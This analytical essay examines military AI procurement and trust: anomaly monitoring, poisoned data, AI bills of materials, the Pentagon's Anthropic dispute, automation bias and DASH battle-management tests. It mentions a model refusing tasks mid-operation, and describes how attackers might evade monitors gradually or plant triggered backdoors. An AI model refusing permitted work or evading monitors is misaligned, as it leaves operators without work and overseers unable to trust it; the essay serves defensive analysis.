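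Marcus Fowler, chief executive of Darktrace Federal, proposed AI that learns how a network normally behaves and flags departures. "I don't learn attacks to predict attacks," he said. "I learn your environment." Such a system might notice an attack that nobody has seen before, and its maker doesn't have to buy training data that somebody else may have poisoned. Signal's article goes too far when it presents this as a way to avoid the risks of starting from a data set, because the customer's network is itself the data set. If an intruder is already inside while the system learns, it learns the intruder's traffic as part of the network's normal behavior.

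Fowler acknowledged a version of this problem for hardware. A compromised device won't "act strange when you plug it in", he said, because a careful attacker will wait until the vetting is over. His answer is to keep monitoring each device and compare its behavior with its past behavior and with that of similar devices. Comparing similar devices helps if an attacker has altered one router in a hundred, but not if the whole batch left the factory with the same flaw.

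Anomaly detection has other gaps. A drone's detector may send the same kind of message whether it reports a truck or an empty road, so a wrong answer would not create unusual network traffic for a monitoring tool to flag. An attacker can change a system slowly, and a monitor that keeps updating its baseline of normal activity may adapt to each step. The attacker can also try to fool the monitor itself, much as Behe's team fooled malware detectors. A unit's behavior changes abruptly when fighting starts, which could set off false alarms just when its staff have the least time to check them.

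The Army has seen some benefit from this kind of monitoring. While it was testing its new command system in 2026, a tool detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it, Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Investigators then had to determine whether someone had compromised the application, but Axios did not report what they found. The episode shows that the Army can isolate a suspect program quickly. The alert could equally have been a false alarm, which in battle might leave a commander without an application they need.

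Fowler gave no detection or false alarm rates, so his claims are still mostly a sales argument. The same is true of much of the market. Tools now address many of these risks, but their effectiveness "can be hard to verify", according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of the Australian guidance. The guidance advises buyers to assess the tools themselves.

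Joel Krooswyk, federal chief technology officer at GitLab, pointed out that fast coding achieves little if the code goes to "a test team that can't test it that fast". GitLab sells software development tools, so it stands to gain from this problem, but Pentagon timelines support his point. In his memo, Hegseth asks for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, while according to Courtney, approval to run software on a service's network routinely takes three to six months or longer. Krooswyk also wanted vendors to be open about their sources and methods, which buyers can require in a contract without buying another product. His advice to rely on well-established companies is weaker because it favors firms like his own.

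### A baseball card instead of a parts list

To get that openness, the Army considered asking for an AI bill of materials in Project Linchpin. This is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its training data and software. Companies worried that it would expose their intellectual property. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, told reporters that the Army did not want to reverse-engineer anyone's product, but it still switched to a summary card. In DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin*, he compared the card to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. Breaking Defense reported that the Army would also improve its own ability to check for bad code and poisoned data.

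If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a popular public image collection, the Army could use full inventories to find every model trained on it the same day. If it had only summary cards, it might have to ask each vendor and trust the replies. The Army's own checks only partly make up for this, because a backdoor may have no effect until its trigger appears. The companies' objection is also reasonable, since choosing and preparing data can be a large part of what they sell, and an attacker could use a leaked inventory to decide which sources to poison. Vendors could reduce both risks by giving the full list only to a small government team, though that team's copy would then be a very attractive target.

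Official guidance has since favored the full inventory. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes a document that the NSA posted as one of its own information sheets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published the guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It tells organizations to "require and maintain" an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation. The NSA had already addressed part of the subject in NSA (2025), which called data "a vital element of the AI supply chain".

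The March revision added advice to quarantine and test outside data before use, and to test models periodically for unexpected behavior, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance also recommends file formats that cannot carry executable code and a register of approved model versions. Some incidents behind this advice are more concrete than anything in Signal's supply chain article. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software without knowing it. Research from 2025 found model files with malicious content on popular sharing sites that security checks there had missed.

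An inventory doesn't prove that the parts are sound. A buyer can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's to confirm that nobody changed it on the way, but the fingerprints will also match if the publisher's copy was already poisoned. Under the guidance, each organization decides which measures to adopt. The defense authorization act of December 2025 goes further for the Pentagon by requiring a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The threats listed in the act include tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks. In April 2026 Courtney was still recommending a standard for AI bills of materials, as something missing from both the act and Hegseth's memo.

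### A supplier that set conditions

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The Signal articles discussed above are older than this decision, and it is unclear whether the magazine covered it. Livingston had raised a related concern in 2022 that private companies can be precarious partners, citing Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing images.

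Anthropic had opposed the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. One of the laws on excluding suppliers requires the government to find that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, according to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors. An openly stated restriction looks quite different from a hidden backdoor, but if a model refuses a task in the middle of an operation, the commander has a problem whatever the reason. The allied guidance also treats a supplier's control over a product as a risk, and suggests agreeing on continuity of service in the contract.

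Courts have disagreed about whether the law covers this kind of risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In August, Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in a separate suit, finding no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the appeal, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is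 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one.

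## When should military users trust an AI system?

Tampering is a good reason to distrust an AI system. In early 2025, AFCEA's president, retired Army lieutenant general Susan Lawrence, made it the focus of a column about trust, *President's Commentary*. She wrote that without cybersecurity, AI programs "will never fully gain the confidence" of troops, intelligence officers and first responders. The column opens with a 2016 experiment in which people trusted a robot too much, following it through a mock fire even though it had malfunctioned.

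Her column combines two aims that can conflict, getting troops to use AI and calibrating their trust in it. Officials who want troops to use AI usually need them to trust it more. Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as far as its reliability in the situation justifies, which sometimes means trusting it less. Both aims require more trust when a platoon ignores a drone detector that is nearly always right. But if most of the detector's flags are wrong and the platoon fires at whatever it flags, trusting it more will get people killed.

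### The robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) ran their main experiment with 26 people. A machine labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a meeting room, taking 13 by an efficient route and 13 by a roundabout one. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an unfamiliar back exit instead of leaving through the marked door they had come in by.

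The university's announcement, GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), quotes Paul Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot, which is true of the 26 in the main experiment but not of all 42 people the team recruited. In an NPR interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two stayed beside it and three went to the front door. So 11 of the 16 people in the small extra trials, which tested worse failures, followed it. In one of those trials, the robot pointed six people toward a dark room with no visible exit, and most still didn't leave the way they had entered.

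The study's groups were small, and most of the volunteers were students. According to slides by a co-author (Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*), the volunteers rated the scene low for realism, and few noticed the exit sign. Those who didn't notice the sign were not choosing the robot over it. The low realism ratings also count against the suggestion in *The Development of Overtrust* that a feeling of real danger may lead people to hand responsibility to a machine.

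People are sometimes less willing to follow a robot that has made mistakes. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 people through an online simulation. When the robot led the way and nobody else was around, 75% followed a robot that had performed well and 60% followed one that had wandered. When a crowd ran the other way, those figures fell to 45% and 12%. A simulation may not predict behavior in a burning building. Wagner (2021) argued for this reason, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, that the field needs real-world experiments.

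None of this supports a general call for more trust. Cybersecurity wouldn't have helped the volunteers, because nobody had hacked the robot. Alan Wagner said in the university's announcement that the more important question might be how to keep people from trusting such robots too much. Excessive trust can also be a security problem. Wagner's slides describe a later study by Booth and colleagues in which students who had recently received security warnings met a robot at a secure door. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% let it in. Fifteen students said afterward that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them opened the door anyway.

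### What an alarm is worth

Morgan Livingston wrote in her 2022 AFCEA article that analysts need to trust a model's sound results and doubt its unsound ones, and that knowing how certain the model's predictions are could help them tell the difference. She added that some defenses against attack make this harder. Differential privacy, for instance, adds random noise so that outsiders can't work out what was in the training data, but the noise also makes the predictions less certain. Better security may therefore make it harder for analysts to judge a result, a trade-off that Lawrence's column doesn't mention.

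Suppose the drone's vehicle detector again searches 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a vehicle, but now finds 95 of them and still wrongly flags 5% of the other images. Of its 590 alarms, 95, or 16%, are correct. Only five of the 9,410 images it doesn't flag contain a vehicle, so an image without an alarm is empty 99.95% of the time. The operator should therefore doubt the detector when it raises an alarm and mostly trust it when it doesn't.

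The right level of trust also changes with the place and the settings:

| Case, with 10,000 images | Alarms | Correct alarms | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicles, detector as above | 590 | 95 (16%) | 5 |
| 5,000 vehicles, same detector | 5,000 | 4,750 (95%) | 250 |
| 100 vehicles, stricter setting that finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.5% | about 120 | 70 (58%) | 30 |

A detector's alarm is far more likely to be correct on a busy supply route than on an empty border road. An operator who learned to trust its alarms on the supply route would trust them far too much on the border.

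A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a filter if a person checks each alarm. At ten seconds per image, checking all 10,000 images takes almost 28 hours, while checking only the 590 that set off alarms takes about 98 minutes. But the alarms alone are far too unreliable to justify firing a weapon.

Acceptable error rates therefore depend on the mission, as Livingston argued. In cheap, fast, low-risk work, analysts may have no time to chase false alarms, while in high-risk work, she wrote, they may need to miss fewer real threats. But the right setting also depends on what people will do with the system's answer, because the level of risk alone doesn't determine which error is worse. A convoy watching for an ambush would rather stop for ten empty trucks than miss one full of gunmen. If a crew is about to strike a truck, a false alarm may lead it to hit a bus full of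 civilians.

Users may trust even a well-tuned system too much, a tendency called automation bias. Richard White, an engineer at the contractor Leidos, warned in AFCEA's *Advice for Military Applied Artificial Intelligence* that users assume they are getting "a trusted answer". In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) cites John Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

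An example shows when that could be true. If a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch 90, ten get through. If an improved version makes ten errors and its users catch none, ten still get through. With fewer than ten errors, the team is safer even if the user is inattentive. Pfaff's paradox is therefore a reason to measure the operator and the machine together, as the CDAO's testing frameworks recommend, rather than to prefer a worse machine.

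### Do explanations help?

DARPA began a program on explainable AI because users could not see how learned models reached their answers. David Gunning, who managed the program, said in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that when an unmanned vehicle returns from a long mission, its operator will want to know why the vehicle succeeded, failed or turned around. When the article was written, the program was in its first phase, and 12 teams were preparing experiments to test whether explanations improved users' performance.

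Gunning's best example was a system that distinguished huskies from wolves. Researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that influenced the answer and found that the system was relying on snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. Explanations are most useful when they help users predict failures like this, and anyone who had seen this one would doubt the system's answer about a husky in snow.

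Other methods in the program were less direct. A team at Berkeley planned to train one network to make decisions and a second to explain them. Another group wanted to build a separate model of what was generally happening inside the black box, though Gunning acknowledged that it might not match the actual algorithm. Such a model could be accurate on ordinary cases but wrong on unusual ones, where the user most needs help.

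An explanation may also persuade people without informing them. In simulated evacuations, Wagner and his colleagues had robots offer apologies, promises and reasons, such as "The other exit is blocked," after performing badly. These messages changed how people behaved without improving the robots' navigation. Apologies and promises won back trust if they came at the right moment. One of Wagner's charts shows trust at about 23% when the message came early and 70% when it came late.

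This suggests a stricter test for an explanation than whether users like it or accept more of the system's answers. An explanation improves calibration only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If explanations raised an operator's acceptance of correct alarms from 80% to 90%, and of false alarms from 40% to 60%, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30. With the 590 alarms above, the operator would accept about ten more correct alarms and 99 more false ones.

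A brief on human-machine teams by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that defense research had focused more on building features such as transparency and explainability into systems than on studying trust itself. CSET called such advances necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust. They may not always be necessary, since someone who makes a few hundred judgments with a detector, and promptly learns which were wrong, may come to know its limits without any explanation. Combat rarely provides such feedback, so users have to get this practice in training.

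### From "responsible AI" to "any lawful use"

When the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy was new, speakers at an AFCEA symposium already wanted different things from it. AFCEA's *Making Sure AI Is Ethical* reports that Melvin Greer, a chief data scientist at Intel, wanted commanders to be able to use AI "without any kind of hesitation". But hesitation is right with the detector on the border road. Thomas Kenney, chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, preferred to build trust in steps. He said that nobody gives an Army private a heavy weapon and all the ammunition and tells them to start shooting.

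Kenney's approach is closer to calibrated trust, if the early steps resemble the later ones. A spotless record in routine logistics is little evidence that a system will perform well at targeting under fire. The two men also disagreed about responsibility. Kenney spread it over the people who write the code, set the requirements and run the tests, while Greer placed it on whoever owns the weapon system. Greer's rule makes clear who must answer for a failure, but a commander can't inspect training data and so still depends on the people Kenney listed to do their jobs.

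The policy they were discussing consisted of a 2021 memo and a later implementation pathway, which the Department of the Air Force describes as guided by ethical principles. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the term another meaning. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, under a heading that replaced "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", the kind of provision at issue in the dispute with Anthropic.

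Truthful answers matter for trust, but a model can mistake snow for a wolf for reasons unrelated to ideology, and it can perform badly at a lawful task. The January language therefore leaves the old question of reliability to the Pentagon's testers. Congress kept some interest in that question. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University, reports that the House and Senate committee versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models.

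### What officials counted in 2026

In December 2025 Hegseth instructed Defense Department personnel to use GenAI.mil (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). In April 2026 Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told an intelligence conference that the office was moving past pilots to bring AI, including agents that carry out tasks in several steps, to many more users. He urged listeners not to assume that old obstacles still stood, and warned that "people that use AI are going to replace those that don't" (AFCEA, *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*). Mapes stressed keeping a human in the loop, but an analyst who hears that warning has a career reason to use the tool and little career reason to report doubts about it.

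His colleague Robert Malpass came closer to describing calibrated trust when he said that the right level may differ between combat and office work, and between human-reviewed and fully automated processes. He said the CDAO's testers were "working tirelessly" on how to evaluate processes that include agents. Neither man gave an error rate or a test result. Malpass said people had used the office's agent-building tool to create 100,000 agents, but that figure measures adoption, not how many of the agents work.

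In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said instructors at Fort Sill teach that a fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. For Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, he put the number at "more than 1,000 a day", then gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days. That total averages 342 a day, about a third of his daily figure for the campaign, although some days may have passed 1,000. The average is still about 25 times what one cell can handle, but it covers a whole campaign, and Stanley did not say how many cells took part or how much of the increase came from AI.

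He gave no error rate either. If, for illustration, 1% of the 342 targets a day were mistaken, that would be three or four a day and 130 over the campaign. A 5% rate would mean 650 over the campaign. A commander therefore can't judge from a count of strikes alone whether the targeting software deserved the reliance that people placed on it. Missy Cummings objected to generative AI in weapons over the same lack of evidence.

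### The Air Force measures its planners

The Air Force has published better numbers from DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In these short experiments in Las Vegas, software teams build AI tools for the officers who direct air battles, then compare crews that use the tools with crews that don't. In AFCEA's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the effort, distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who helps shape a decision, from a human *on* the loop, who makes final choices after a computer has sorted and ranked the options.

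The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for each target. The tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

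That is about 300 options per problem, and a person reading them as they arrived would have 0.6 seconds for each. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 would be invalid. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative to the program, said that some proposals called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He expected that a human would need to check the plans "for the foreseeable future" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). A human can do that only if the software first cuts the list to a few options, so the quality of the options that the human sees depends heavily on how the software ranks them.

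In the third sprint, the tools had to build whole courses of action, such as several routes for a bomber with the tankers and jamming each would need. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Signal's article omits these scores. It also dates the sprint to December 2025, though the Air Force's photographs of it are from September.

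The gap between 48% and 97% is large, but it compares typical human work with the best of seven teams' tools. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans, or who judged them. Signal called weather a key focus of the third sprint, but Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus", and people had to enter closures and delays by hand. The sprint was therefore a weak test of whether the software's trouble with clouds had been fixed.

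DASH shows that testers can measure part of a plan's quality. Fuel, range, timing and cloud cover have checkable answers, and a plan that gets them wrong is bad whatever the enemy does. Pfaff would object that nobody can score a plan the way they score a vehicle detector, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a bad plan may succeed by luck. He is right about whether a plan is wise, so a commander has least reason to defer to a score of 97% when judging what the enemy intends and which risks are worth taking.

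Henley reports that the crews' trust rose during the sprint. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who arrived skeptical, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That sounds like well-calibrated trust, since she valued the tool and knew it was incomplete. But Henley doesn't report how often the crews accepted an unworkable plan or rejected a good one. Testers could find out by planting known bad plans among good ones and counting how many the crews approve.

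The 2026 experiments have kept focusing on speed and workload. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in one of them. After the sprint that ended in September, its research lead, Elizabeth Frost, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources (Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). This improves safety only if the operator uses some of those resources for checking. To keep checking possible, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle network programs, had suggested in 2025 beginning with narrow tasks, in which experienced people still have a good idea of what the right answer should look like.
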